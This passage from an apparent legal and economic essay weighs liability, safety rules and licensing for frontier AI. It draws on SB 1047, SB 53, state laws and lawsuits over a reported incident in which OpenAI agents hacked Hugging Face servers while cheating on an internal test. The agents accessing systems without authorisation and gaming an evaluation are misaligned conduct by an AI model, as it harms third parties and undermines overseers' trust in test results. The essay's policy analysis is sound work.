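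LASST also had to show that it had suffered an injury of its own, since it doesn't own any of the servers. It says that its staff diverted dozens of hours from other projects to brief regulators and the public about the incident. It asks only for court orders and legal fees, not damages. One of the orders would forbid OpenAI from knowingly accessing other people's computers without authorisation, whether directly or through its agents. The law already forbids that, so the order would mainly let a judge punish a repeat as contempt of court. Tyler Whitmer, LASST's founder, told Lotz that he hopes an injunction would push OpenAI and the rest of the industry to change how they develop models.

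California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, filed the state's own suit on 16 November, alleging unfair business practices and public nuisance (interference with rights that a community shares). *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) reports that Bonta considers the attack "entirely foreseeable" given OpenAI's security practices. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports a company spokesman's reply that the suit appears to single out OpenAI over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. That reply may help to show that OpenAI was no more careless than its rivals, but it also makes it harder to argue that nobody could have foreseen the problem.

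The state's suit also shows how hard it can be to learn what happened. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the complaint accuses OpenAI of answering subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted messages. If an attorney general with subpoena powers has this much trouble getting information, a water company would probably have more.

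### What would a damages claim have recovered?

Hugging Face is the obvious plaintiff, but it hasn't sued. *Hugging Face's CEO isn't suing OpenAI over the AI hack* (TechSpot, 2026) reports that the company's chief executive instead asked for $100 million of computing power and complete records of what the agents did. OpenAI had agreed to neither request by 27 July, according to *Hugging Face wants $100mn of compute from OpenAI* (Constantin, 2026). Whitmer thinks there are "structural reasons" why Hugging Face hasn't sued. A liability rule deters less if those entitled to sue under it prefer not to.

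If Hugging Face sued and won, it would probably recover fairly little by the standards of this industry. The computer crime law that LASST invokes lets a system's owner recover compensatory damages, including the reasonable cost of checking whether an intruder altered the system. Hugging Face could claim the cost of investigating, replacing credentials and rebuilding servers, and perhaps of compensating the five customers. An ordinary negligence claim might add nothing, because courts often refuse to compensate financial losses when the defendant hasn't injured anyone or damaged physical property.

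Suppose, for illustration, that these costs came to $10 million. A developer that expected the running example's $300 million precaution to prevent one Hugging Face incident, and nothing worse, would be spending $300 million to save $10 million. Even if a court awarded the full $100 million that Hugging Face asked for, which was never a measure of its losses, the precaution would cost three times what it saved.

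The state's penalties would not close the gap. California is seeking $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants, OpenAI and the foundation connected with it. If a judge counted all 80 loss-of-control incidents as violations by both, the total would be $400,000. Counting each of the 700 agents instead would bring it to $3.5 million. The state also wants OpenAI to surrender any profits from the alleged violations, which could come to more, but it isn't clear that OpenAI profited from agents cheating on an internal test.

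A small award could still be correct, since the actual harm was modest. The incident is alarming because the same failure might do far more harm with a more capable model or a more important target, and compensatory damages don't account for that risk. Weil's punitive damages for near misses are meant to do so. Reputational damage, legal fees and regulators' attention may well have cost OpenAI far more than any award would.

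### Where the law draws the line

The two best-known California bills and a federal draft that Anthropic wrote in 2026 define a catastrophe in similar ways, with some important differences. Politico obtained the Anthropic draft, and TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) describes its main terms.

| | Money | People | Causes that count | What the definition controls |
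|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (vetoed in 2024) | At least $500 million | "Mass casualties", with no number | Weapons, cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, largely unsupervised criminal conduct, and comparably grave harms | Which models a developer may not release |
| SB 53 (signed in 2025) | More than $1 billion | More than 50 dead or seriously injured | Expert-level help with a weapon, unsupervised cyberattacks or serious crimes, and escape from control | Which risks the developer must plan for and report |
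| Anthropic's draft (2026) | At least $1 billion | About 50 dead or seriously injured | Biological weapons, cyberattacks and escape from control | Which models the government could block |

None of these definitions sets the amount that a victim can recover. The states have mostly used them for paperwork requirements. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes the laws in California, New York and Illinois as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. A drafter who borrows one of these definitions for a liability statute is using it for a new purpose, and some of its gaps will matter more.

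The most obvious gap is harm just below the threshold. TechSpot points out that, under Anthropic's draft, the government couldn't block a model on the grounds that it might do $999 million of damage or kill 49 people. The ruined pumps, at $40 million, amount to 4 per cent of the $1 billion threshold. Pho (2026) reports in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that SB 53 did not cover the OpenAI hack. Scott Wiener, who wrote both California bills as a state senator, calls this a mistake. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* that even OpenAI asked California to strengthen the act after the incident.

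A high threshold still makes sense if ordinary tort claims cover the smaller cases, but the statute has to say that it preserves those claims. Otherwise a developer will argue that the legislature meant to rule out all liability below the threshold.

Requiring the damage to come from a "single incident" could also cause disputes. If one worm wrecked $40 million of pumps at each of 26 water companies, the total would pass the $1 billion threshold. But if the worm spread over several months, or the criminal changed it halfway through, the developer's lawyers would argue that there had been several incidents, each too small to count. SB 1047 would have partly avoided this problem by counting a series of cyberattacks on critical infrastructure together. Its threshold was also lower, at $500 million, so damage at 13 of the companies would have been enough.

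SB 53 also treats hacking and weapons differently. Its weapons provision applies even when a person is in charge, but its cyberattack provision covers only attacks that the model carries out without meaningful human oversight. The criminal who built the worm was directing the model, so the attack on the water companies might fall outside the definition however much damage it did. SB 1047 would have covered such an attack if the model had given precise instructions for it. A liability bill that copied SB 53's wording could exclude the most familiar kind of AI-assisted disaster.

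A hospital network that lost a month of appointments, or a company whose secret code appeared online, might be badly harmed yet suffer little of the death, injury or property damage that SB 53 counts. A drafter who wants to include such losses should name them, because courts disagree about when data counts as property.

Finally, the drafter has to decide whether the threshold applies to harm that happened or harm that could have happened. SB 53 defines a risk, so a developer has to plan for a billion-dollar disaster before one has occurred. A statute that gives victims a right to damages would more naturally require actual harm, which is easier to prove but would exclude the Hugging Face incident entirely. A threshold based on potential harm might cover the incident, but the parties would then have to argue at trial over what 700 agents would have done if their goal had been something more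 valuable than test answers.

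## Choosing between liability, prescriptive rules and licensing

A safety rule would avoid that argument, because an inspector can enforce it before anything has gone wrong. But somebody then has to decide in advance which precautions developers must take. Economists were studying this trade-off decades before anyone proposed regulating frontier AI. Shavell (1983), in *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, compares the two approaches on four points: whether companies or officials know more about the risk, whether a company could pay for the harm, whether it might escape a lawsuit, and what each system costs to run. (The *Journal of Legal Studies* published the paper in 1984.)

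### Shavell's four tests

Companies usually know more than officials about the particular risks they create. Shavell (1983), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, gives the example of a man who chops down a tree in his backyard and hits his neighbour's garage. No safety agency could know as much about that tree as he does. A frontier developer has a similar advantage with its own models. For example, OpenAI's own on-call staff saw the June alert before the Hugging Face break-in.

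Officials may know more than developers about weapons. Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026) quotes a Senate committee aide who thinks that testing a model's ability to design a biological or nuclear weapon might need national security expertise, while outside testers might be better placed to check whether agents deceive their operators or escape. In principle, the government could tell developers what it knows and leave the rest to liability. Shavell assumes that it can't, because such knowledge is sometimes too complex or technical to pass on, though with weapons secrecy is probably the bigger obstacle.

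Even a well-informed company can misjudge its own model, and competition makes these misjudgments more dangerous. Van der Merwe and colleagues compare the problem to the winner's curse, in which the winner of an auction tends to be the bidder who overvalued the item most. Suppose five developers have equally dangerous models, and their estimates of the risk are correct on average. The developer with the lowest estimate will be the most eager to release, so the first release will probably come from a company that thinks its model is safer than it is. A mandatory precaution applies to that company regardless of its own estimate of the risk.

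Liability's biggest weakness is that a developer may be unable to pay for all the harm it causes. In Shavell's model, a company expects to pay q × min(h, y) if an accident happens, where q is the chance of a lawsuit, h is the harm and y is the company's assets. The developer in the running example buys the $300 million precaution only if it expects to pay at least $600 billion for the $1 trillion disaster. If it had assets of $700 billion and put q at 60 per cent, it would expect to pay $420 billion and would skip the precaution. A regulator could order it to spend the $300 million, which it can easily afford.

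A company may also never be sued. Shavell mentions harm that victims can't trace, harm that takes years to appear, and harm spread so thinly that no single victim finds it worth suing. A biological attack could easily fall into the first group. So could a much smaller crime, such as a criminal using a model to steal someone's bank login. The victim may never learn that AI was involved, as van der Merwe et al. point out. Hugging Face hasn't sued, even though it knew whose agents had broken in.

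The usual remedy is to increase the damages. Shavell's 2008 survey explains that if victims recover in only a fraction q of cases, multiplying the award by 1/q restores the incentive. If only one water company in four could prove its case, that company would receive $160 million for $40 million of ruined pumps. But this works only if the developer can pay the larger sum, so it would not help with a $1 trillion disaster. Judges also sometimes limit a company's liability for very large harms because they consider "enormous" liability unfair.

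Liability costs less to administer than regulation. Courts act only after harm occurs, whereas a regulator has to pay its staff every year. If reasonable care eliminated a risk, liability would deter carelessness without anyone filing a suit. This advantage is smaller for frontier AI than for most activities, because there are few developers to supervise. Suppose an agency cost $200 million a year and reviewed ten releases a year like the one in the running example. It would spend $20 million on each release, compared with an expected harm of $1 billion.

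On these tests, weapons are the best fit for regulation, and liability is much more likely to work for loss of control than for weapons. But liability is weaker for the very largest disasters, whatever their cause, because developers couldn't pay for all the harm.

### The case for rules and licences

If they had to choose between regulation and tort law, van der Merwe and colleagues would probably choose regulation. Besides the problems of payment and tracing, they worry that judges and juries may be unable to tell whether a developer took reasonable care in such a technical field. Courts would normally rely on expert witnesses, but many of the leading researchers have close professional and social ties to the companies.

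*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung et al., 2023) had made a fuller case for regulation. It argued that dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly and spread quickly, and that it is hard to stop people misusing a model after release. It proposed that governments set safety standards, require developers to register and report, and enforce the standards, possibly through licences. Altman, Blumenthal and Hawley all called for licensing the same year.

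Licensing shifts the consequences of missing information onto the developer. California's attorney general has struggled to get documents from OpenAI after the event. An official who can withhold approval needs a subpoena much less, because a developer that won't explain its tests can't release its model. Approval also comes before release, when the harm can still be avoided. This matters most for models that anyone can download, since the developer can't recall them later.

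### What a mandate can gain or lose

Suppose a regulator orders the developer in the running example to take the $300 million precaution. The precaution cuts expected harm by $500 million, so society gains $200 million. But if the regulator has underestimated the cost and it is really $800 million, perhaps because the precaution also blocks many useful answers, the order leaves society $300 million worse off.

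The table compares the mandate with leaving the decision to the developer, which knows the true cost.

| | Society's gain if the true cost is $300 million | Society's gain if the true cost is $800 million |
|---|---|---|
| The regulator orders the precaution | $200 million | −$300 million |
| The developer decides, expecting to pay $1 trillion for the disaster | $200 million | Nothing |
| The developer decides, expecting to pay $400 billion | Nothing | Nothing |

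Full liability gives the best result in both columns. Weak liability avoids the expensive mistake only because the developer never buys the precaution. If π is the probability that the true cost is $800 million, the mandate gains 200 − 500π million dollars on average, so it beats weak liability when π is below 40 per cent. A regulator therefore doesn't have to be especially well informed to improve on a developer that expects to pay for only part of the harm.

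A uniform rule can also work badly when models differ in risk. If a second developer's release has only a 1-in-5,000 chance of causing the same disaster, halving that chance is worth $100 million. Making this developer spend $300 million therefore loses $200 million, which cancels out the gain from regulating the first. Shavell proves more generally that when a regulator can't distinguish between companies, it does best by setting the standard for the average risk. Safer companies then spend too much and more dangerous ones too little.

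Licensing could reduce this problem because an official would look at each model separately. No agency could inspect every backyard tree, but one could plausibly examine every frontier model if developers release only a few dozen a year. The agency would still need to reliably distinguish a 1-in-1,000 risk from a 1-in-5,000 risk, and nobody has shown they can measure a frontier model's danger that precisely.

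### Weil's reply

Weil answered van der Merwe and his colleagues directly. Under his own plan, juries would award punitive damages for near misses, and a standard objection is that catastrophic risk is difficult to estimate. He replies that every policy depends on such an estimate, at least implicitly. A regulator deciding how strict to be has to guess before a model's release how dangerous it is, whereas a jury has more evidence because it makes its guess after a particular system has failed in a particular way.

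A jury does have better information after the harm than a regulator has beforehand, but that comparison makes liability look better than it is. Somebody has to choose the precautions before release under either system, and under liability the developer does. The jury's information makes the damages more accurate, but it comes too late to prevent the harm that led to the case, and after a full-scale catastrophe there may be nobody left to pay. It is more relevant to compare the estimates that the developer and the regulator would make before release. Weil would still favour the developer, because it knows its own systems better.

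He also argues that good rules are mostly unnecessary. If a precaution clearly passes a cost-benefit test, a developer that expects to pay for the harm will probably adopt it anyway. The rules that change behavior will then be those requiring precautions that don't clearly pass, and some of those rules will be too strict or even counterproductive. But this holds only if the developer expects to pay for nearly all the harm. In the table, the $300 million precaution clearly passes the test, yet a developer that expects to pay $400 billion doesn't adopt it. Weil's argument against rules therefore depends on the punitive damages and compulsory insurance that he also proposes, and good rules are still needed until a legislature or the courts adopt something like them.

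Weil's best argument is that developers who have to pay for harm have a reason to look for safeguards that nobody has invented yet. A regulator can make companies adopt an established safety practice, but it can't order them to discover a better one, and a company that only has to meet a standard can stop once it has done so. This is a serious limitation because, as Weil points out, nobody currently knows how to make arbitrarily capable AI systems safe. Weil thinks that only strict liability creates this incentive. Van der Merwe and his co-authors agree that strict liability creates it most clearly, but add that negligence liability can also push a company beyond what regulations require, at least as far as the industry's own standards.

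The two articles disagree less than their titles suggest. Weil accepts that developers may be unable to protect their models from hackers working for a foreign government, and suggests some prescriptive security rules along with direct government help. He thinks open-source models may also need direct regulation. He admits that liability works badly if small failures are unlikely to come before a catastrophe. He sees no strong reason to expect this in general, but biological weapons look like a plausible exception.

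Van der Merwe and his colleagues want tort law to continue after a regulator is in place. They disagree with Weil mainly about which instrument to rely on most.

### Delay, capture and entrenched incumbents

A licence costs society something even when the official approves the model. In the running example, the release is worth $600 million to the developer and $1.4 billion to everyone else. Suppose those benefits arrive evenly over two years, after which a newer model replaces it. A three-month review would then lose an eighth of them, or $250 million. This is more than the $200 million that society gains if the review leads to the $300 million precaution. A 45-day review would lose about $123 million and leave a net gain of $77 million. (These figures ignore any harm that the delay itself prevents.)

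The delay might be much shorter if officials tested the model while the developer was still running its own tests, or longer if the agency were short of staff. Legislators can limit the delay by setting a deadline, but they have to decide what happens if the agency misses it. If the model were approved automatically, the developer would have a reason to overwhelm the agency with paperwork. With automatic refusal, the deadline would not push the agency to hurry.

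Regulators can also become too sympathetic to the companies they supervise, which economists call capture. Van der Merwe and colleagues think tort law is less vulnerable to capture, because a company would have to influence many courts in different states instead of one central agency. They add that tort law isn't immune, since industries have long lobbied legislatures to restrict lawsuits. Capture does the most damage if a licence also protects its holder from being sued, because a developer favoured by the agency could then escape both regulation and liability.

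Licensing may also protect large companies from new competitors. If an application costs $50 million, a developer with $20 billion in revenue spends 0.25 per cent of its revenue on applying, while a rival with $500 million spends 10 per cent. This is a reasonable ground for suspicion when the head of a leading developer proposes a licensing agency, as Altman did in 2023, although he could have been right even if he was acting out of self-interest.

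The usual solution is to exempt small developers by setting thresholds for computing power or revenue, as many AI bills do. That makes sense if small companies can't build the most dangerous models, but it becomes riskier as training gets cheaper.

Liability without compulsory insurance has the opposite bias. A developer worth $10 billion can't lose more than that, so halving a 1-in-1,000 chance of disaster is worth at most $5 million to its owners. For a developer worth $400 billion, the figure is $200 million. The smaller company can therefore skip precautions that its larger rival would buy, and may release sooner as a result. Legislatures probably shouldn't help new competitors by letting them take bigger risks with other people's lives.

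### Checks before release

The European Union's AI Act imposes detailed duties on developers without requiring a licence. Since August 2025 it has required developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to test the models, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The act presumes that a model poses such a risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, finds similar duties in American state laws, including writing a safety framework and assessing dangerous capabilities.

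A developer in Europe doesn't have to wait for approval, but the European Commission can fine it up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with more than $10 billion in turnover, the maximum fine exceeds the cost of the $300 million precaution, so the company would do better to comply if it were sure of being caught and fined the maximum. California's maximum of $1 million per violation is far less than the precaution costs. The European fine also avoids the problem of ability to pay, because it only has to exceed what the developer saves by breaking the rule, after allowing for the chance of getting away with it, rather than equal the harm from a catastrophe.

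In the United States, Hawley and Blumenthal have moved from their 2023 licensing framework to a bill for a federal evaluation program. In September 2026 they pressed congressional leaders for a vote, writing that "Industry-led evaluations are not enough" (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). The version they introduced in 2025 would bar developers from releasing an advanced model without taking part in the program. This is weaker than a licence because the developer must be evaluated but doesn't have to pass.

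Senator Maria Cantwell, the leading Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, went further in October 2026. The committee's *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI* (2026) calls for federal standards written by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Developers could not release a covered model until an independent audit confirmed that it met those standards. This is close to licensing, with an auditor in place of an official. Roll Call reports that the framework has no legislative text and that Cantwell's staff had not decided how to enforce it, though they mentioned civil or criminal penalties.

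| Proposal or law | Who examines the model? | What could stop a release? | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | The developer, under the Commission's supervision | An order from the Commission to restrict or withdraw the model | In force |
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | A federal evaluation program | Refusing to take part | Awaiting a vote in September 2026 |
| Cantwell's framework | Government and independent testers, then an independent auditor | Failing the audit | No bill text in October 2026 |
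| Senate negotiators' draft | Federal officials | A government decision to block the model | Talks stalled by late September 2026 |

The negotiators' draft combines a duty of care with the power to block unsafe models (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). Senator Mark Warner's Secure AI Development Act would introduce tests before deployment but leave incident reporting voluntary (IAPP, *Congressional stalemates take wind out of US digital policy sails*). Another bill, which opponents blocked in September 2026, would have required 45 days of access to new models before release. If this had delayed a release by the full 45 days, it would have used up a quarter to a half of a closed model's three-to-six-month lead over open-source models.

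Solender also mentions a bill from Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran that would require a "kill switch" that a human can activate. This is a prescriptive rule in its simplest form, and an inspector could easily check that the switch exists. But a rule about equipment would not have corrected OpenAI's decision to restart the evaluations two days after it took a compromised system offline in July 2026.

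California is building up a profession of outside assessors. IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* describes two new laws. One requires a state agency to designate independent organisations to assess the risks of new frontier models, and the other creates a registry of AI auditors. Such assessors could also help in lawsuits. A water company that couldn't find out which tests a developer ran might learn a good deal from an auditor's report, if the law let the company see it.

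### When a combination works better

Shavell shows that the best choice depends on how much of the harm a company expects to pay for. If it expects to pay for all of it, liability alone is best, because a rule could only force the company away from the right level of care. If it expects to pay very little, regulation alone is best and lawsuits add nothing. In between, combining the two is usually better than using either alone, because the rule sets a minimum level of care and the threat of a lawsuit leads the more dangerous companies to do more.

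In his numerical example, companies would cause between $10,000 and $100,000 of harm in an accident, and a regulator that can't tell them apart would do best to require each to spend $86.12 on care. If companies can also be sued, and each has $80,000 in assets and a 90 per cent chance of facing a suit, the best required amount falls to $70, because most of them will spend more than that anyway. But if each has only $60,000 and a 50 per cent chance of facing a suit, liability is too weak to make any company exceed the regulator's standard, so the best required amount remains $86.12.

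Adding one more precaution to the running example shows the same pattern. Suppose the developer's engineers think of a $40 million safeguard that the regulator has never heard of. It addresses failures that the $300 million precaution doesn't, and removes a further quarter of the original risk. That reduction is worth $250 million to society, so the net gain is $210 million.

- If the developer expects to pay less than $160 billion for the disaster, it won't buy either precaution voluntarily. A mandate secures the expensive one, and liability adds nothing.
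- Between $160 billion and $600 billion, liability makes it buy the cheap safeguard but not the expensive one. A mandate and liability together secure both, for a total gain of $410 million.
- Above $600 billion, it buys both without a mandate.

Even the most valuable developers are likely to be in the middle range for a $1 trillion disaster, once they allow for the chance that a lawsuit fails, and a small developer would be in the lowest. This is a better argument for combining the instruments than the common idea that two kinds of control must be safer than one.

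Economists have found another reason to combine liability with safety regulation. Kolstad, Ulen and Johnson (1990), in *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation*, show that negligence liability alone is inefficient when companies can't predict how a court will judge their precautions, because they may take too few or too many. Adding a safety standard can correct this. Like Shavell, they conclude that the standard should be lower than it would be without liability. Ewerhart and Schmitz (1998), in a comment with the same title, point out that the argument needs an additional assumption, which they call mild.

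*The complementary role of liability and safety regulation* reaches a similar result because courts can't fully compensate someone who has died, so negligence liability alone doesn't produce the right level of care. This reasoning applies directly to catastrophes. The article recommends a regulatory standard below the level of care that courts demand, which fits the usual legal rule that a company can obey every safety regulation and still be negligent.

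This suggests that a law should require the precautions officials understand well, such as testing for known dangers and securing models against theft, and leave liability to encourage the rest. The required minimum should be higher if the government has good reason to think that developers underestimate the danger. When Shavell extends his model to this case, the best standard alongside liability rises from $70 to $81 if the true risk is higher than companies believe, and falls to zero if the true risk is low enough that companies already overestimate it. People who think catastrophic risk is mostly imaginary can therefore accept Shavell's theory and still oppose regulation.

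Schwartzstein and Shleifer also offer a respectable argument for letting regulation replace lawsuits entirely. They assume that both courts and regulators make mistakes about which precautions are worthwhile, and find that blocking lawsuits may be efficient when an activity's social benefits exceed the harm that too few precautions could cause. The release in the running example could meet that condition, with $2 billion in benefits against $1 billion in expected harm. If fear of mistaken verdicts led the developer to cancel the release, society would lose far more than the lawsuits could save.

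But a developer that is shielded from lawsuits has no financial reason to buy the $40 million safeguard. Van der Merwe and colleagues argue more generally that protecting developers who follow the rules would discourage them from doing better, and could "ossify" safety practices while the field is still young. With both the mandate and liability, the release is worth $1.41 billion to society after all costs. With the mandate and a complete shield from lawsuits, it is worth $1.2 billion. The shield is therefore worthwhile only if the developer would otherwise have more than about a 15 per cent chance of cancelling the release. A developer that expected to pay $400 billion if the disaster happened would still expect to make $160 million from the release after buying both precautions, so it would probably go ahead without the shield.

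## Writing the duty: liability tied to a safety protocol

A legislature that knows less than the developers can let them write the rule. Each developer sets out its own precautions in a safety protocol, and the law holds it responsible for the protocol's quality. In principle this uses the developer's knowledge without deferring to it entirely, because a court can later decide that the protocol was too weak. SB 1047 put this idea into statutory language.

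### The text of SB 1047

The final text, which the California Legislature passed in August 2024, covered a model if training it took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million of computing power. A company that fine-tuned such a model (trained it further) would have become the developer of a new covered model if it used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and spent more than $10 million. From 2027 a state agency could have changed the operation thresholds. The dollar thresholds would have risen only with inflation.

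Before training began, the developer had to secure the model against theft and misuse, be able to shut it down, and write a protocol. The shutdown duty applied only to copies under the developer's control, so a company that published a model didn't have to shut down copies held by others. The protocol had to describe the tests, the safeguards and the conditions for a shutdown precisely enough for an outsider to check whether the developer had followed it. It also had to contain protections that would satisfy the developer's duty of reasonable care if they worked. Developer A might well have broken this last requirement while following its plan exactly, because the plan covered every heading but included no test for malicious software.

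Before release, the developer had to assess whether the model could cause or materially enable a critical harm, and record its tests in enough detail for someone else to repeat them. It had to take reasonable care to install safeguards and to ensure that people could trace the model's actions back to it. Traceability would have helped victims prove causation. If an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained, the developer could not release the model.

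An outside auditor with access to unredacted documents would have checked compliance every year from 2026. A senior executive would also have had to sign a yearly statement that included an assessment of the risk that the protocol might not be enough. A plaintiff's lawyer would probably have looked to that assessment first for evidence.

The bill did not define reasonable care but listed four factors for courts to treat as "relevant but not conclusive": the quality of the protocol, how faithfully the developer followed it, how it compared with the protocols of developers with similarly powerful models, and how rigorously the developer investigated and managed the risk. *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary*, a plain-language guide to the amended bill, points out that ordinary tort law already requires reasonable care. The bill mostly gave courts guidance on how to assess it.

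The Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024) described liability for models that developers "directly control". The bill went further by also requiring safeguards for derivatives, such as copies that other people had combined with their own software. But its definition of derivatives mistakenly counted fine-tuned copies only if the fine-tuning took no more than 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. Read literally, this excluded a model whose safeguards a criminal had removed with $50,000 of fine-tuning, which the drafters surely wanted to cover. A court might still have applied the law by finding that the original model had "materially enabled" the harm, but the definition is a poor template for other laws.

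### Could the state have sued before any harm?

The answer depends on the remedy, because the enforcement clause set different conditions for each.

| What the attorney general could seek | Did anyone have to suffer harm first? |
|---|---|
| A fine on the developer of up to 10 per cent of the model's training compute cost, then up to 30 per cent for later violations | Yes, unless the violation posed an imminent risk or threat to public safety |
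| A court order, such as an order to install a missing safeguard | No |
| Compensatory damages | The clause set no condition, but there must be a loss to compensate |
| Punitive damages | Yes in practice, plus the usual proof of malice, oppression or fraud |
| Penalties for mistreating whistleblowers, and smaller fines on auditors and computing providers | No |

The state could have sued a developer before any harm occurred, but for most violations it could have obtained only a court order and its legal costs. A developer would not have faced a fine just for publishing a vague protocol or publishing it late.

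The clause could have caused trouble in two ways. An ambitious attorney general might have argued that "imminent" applied only to "risk", so that any "threat to public safety" justified a fine. The clause also allowed a fine for any injury or property damage that resulted from a developer breaking one of its duties, even if it was not a critical harm. If leaving out the $2 million safeguard violated the bill, the $40 million of ruined pumps would have exposed the developer to a fine.

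The size of that fine would have depended on the cost of training, regardless of the damage caused. For a model trained with $500 million of computing power, the maximum would have been $50 million for a first violation and $150 million for a later one. Both are far above California's present maximum of $1 million, but $50 million is a sixth of what the $300 million precaution in the running example costs. Fines of this kind also shrink as training gets cheaper. If another developer could train an equally dangerous model for $110 million, its first fine could not exceed $11 million.

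The bill gave victims no right to sue, but it preserved remedies under existing law, including ordinary tort claims. The attorney general could have recovered damages, but the bill did not specify whether victims would receive the money, which a drafter should make clear.

### How the bill moved towards deterrence

An earlier version was much tougher. According to a letter Anthropic (2024) sent to the legislature on 23 July, this version required tests good enough to give "reasonable assurance" that a model would not cause a catastrophe, created a Frontier Model Division to write guidance, and let the state seek large penalties even if nobody had been hurt. Anthropic declined to support it, arguing that nobody yet knew which precautions work best, so officials might enforce the wrong ones. As evidence, it said that its leaders had spent months drafting its own protocol, and that applying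 the protocol to a single product launch still uncovered many ambiguities.

Anthropic proposed deterrence instead. A developer would have to publish a safety protocol but could choose its contents. Before any harm occurred, the state could act only if a developer failed to write, publish or follow a protocol, lied about it, or created an imminent risk of catastrophe. After a catastrophe, the quality of the protocol would help determine whether the developer had taken reasonable care.

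In the letter, Anthropic also explained why a developer should answer for other people's crimes. If a terrorist uses a laptop to plan an attack, no court blames the laptop's manufacturer, which has no realistic way to prevent it. But a developer can train a model to refuse to help with one. Anthropic concluded that whoever trains a model has a duty to investigate catastrophic misuse and take reasonable measures against it. Developers who didn't believe in certain risks could ignore them, it wrote, "though they do so at their own peril".

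The August amendments made roughly half the changes Anthropic wanted. They dropped the proposed division, narrowed the fines, and made the protocol's quality a factor in judging reasonable care. They still allowed court orders before harm occurred, and they kept the audits and a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, which Anthropic had wanted to extend to 15 days. On 21 August Anthropic (2024) told Newsom that the new version's benefits likely outweighed its costs, though it wasn't certain. One remaining worry was that auditors would have to check every requirement in the bill, including the duty to take reasonable care. An auditor might then decide how much safety was enough before anything had gone wrong.

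Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI, supported the bill, as did Elon Musk. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (2024) wrote to Scott Wiener that the bill would "hinder innovation and investment". Some Democrats were still dissatisfied after the amendments. A letter published by the House Science Committee Democrats (2024) on 19 August said the bill had improved but still had "substantial problems with the underlying construct of the bill".

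Newsom's stated reasons for the veto had little to do with liability. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, when smaller specialised ones might be just as dangerous, and so could give the public "a false sense of security". He also objected that it applied strict standards to a large model's most basic functions, whether or not the model was being used in a high-risk setting. He wanted any law to rest on an empirical analysis of where AI systems and their capabilities were heading.

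The point about smaller models is a fair criticism of the threshold, but it supports covering more models, not fewer. Newsom's complaint about basic functions is weaker, because the same model that drafts emails for one customer can write a worm for another. Its abilities matter more than what most people use it for. Newsom agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, and wrote that "Safety protocols must be adopted".

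Mowshowitz (2024), in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, replied that the bill mostly required developers to "have a policy at all, tell us what it is and then follow it". That understates SB 1047, under which the quality of the policy also mattered, but it describes the laws that followed much better.

### What the states enacted instead

After the veto, state bills focused more on transparency and less on liability, as the Carnegie Endowment (2025) observed. SB 53 became weaker as it moved through the California legislature. The July 2025 analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), describes amendments that would have required yearly audits from 2030. Developers would have had to disclose whether they could shut a model down, but would not have needed the ability to do so. By September, the same committee reported that the audit requirement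 had been removed and the maximum fine had fallen from $10 million to $1 million.

A smaller change narrowed the definition of a reportable incident. In July, a loss of control counted if it caused death, injury or damage to "rights in money or property". By September, it counted only if it caused death or bodily injury. Under the earlier wording, OpenAI might have had to report the Hugging Face break-in.

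New York's legislature initially went further. The RAISE Act, as first passed in June 2025, would have barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on condition that the legislature amend it. The amendment, signed in March 2026, removed the ban on risky releases and, according to IAPP's *The new frontier*, brought New York "neatly into alignment with California".

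Illinois added the yearly audits that California had dropped. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* otherwise uses much of California's language.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Must the developer follow its own protocol? | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Must the protocol meet a standard of reasonable care? | Yes | No | No | No |
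| Does the law ban unreasonably risky releases? | Yes | No | No | No |
| Yearly outside audit? | Yes | No | No | Yes, from 2028 |
| Deadline for reporting most serious incidents | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Maximum fine on a developer | 10 per cent of training compute cost, then 30 per cent | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Can victims sue under the law itself? | No | No | No | No |

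None of the three enacted laws contains a general duty to avoid causing a catastrophe. A developer must describe how it assesses and reduces the risk, and then do what it described. It also must not mislead the public about the risk, although honest and reasonable mistakes are exempt. But no official can fine a developer for having inadequate safeguards.

The Illinois act rules out any private right of action "associated with violations of this Act" but preserves all rights and remedies under existing law. A water company in Illinois could therefore still sue for negligence. It would want to tell the jury that the developer had broken its own framework, and the developer would reply that this was in effect a private action under the act. The water company probably has the better argument, since using a statute as evidence of carelessness is different from suing under it. The legislature could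 have avoided the dispute by stating in the act whether plaintiffs may use such evidence.

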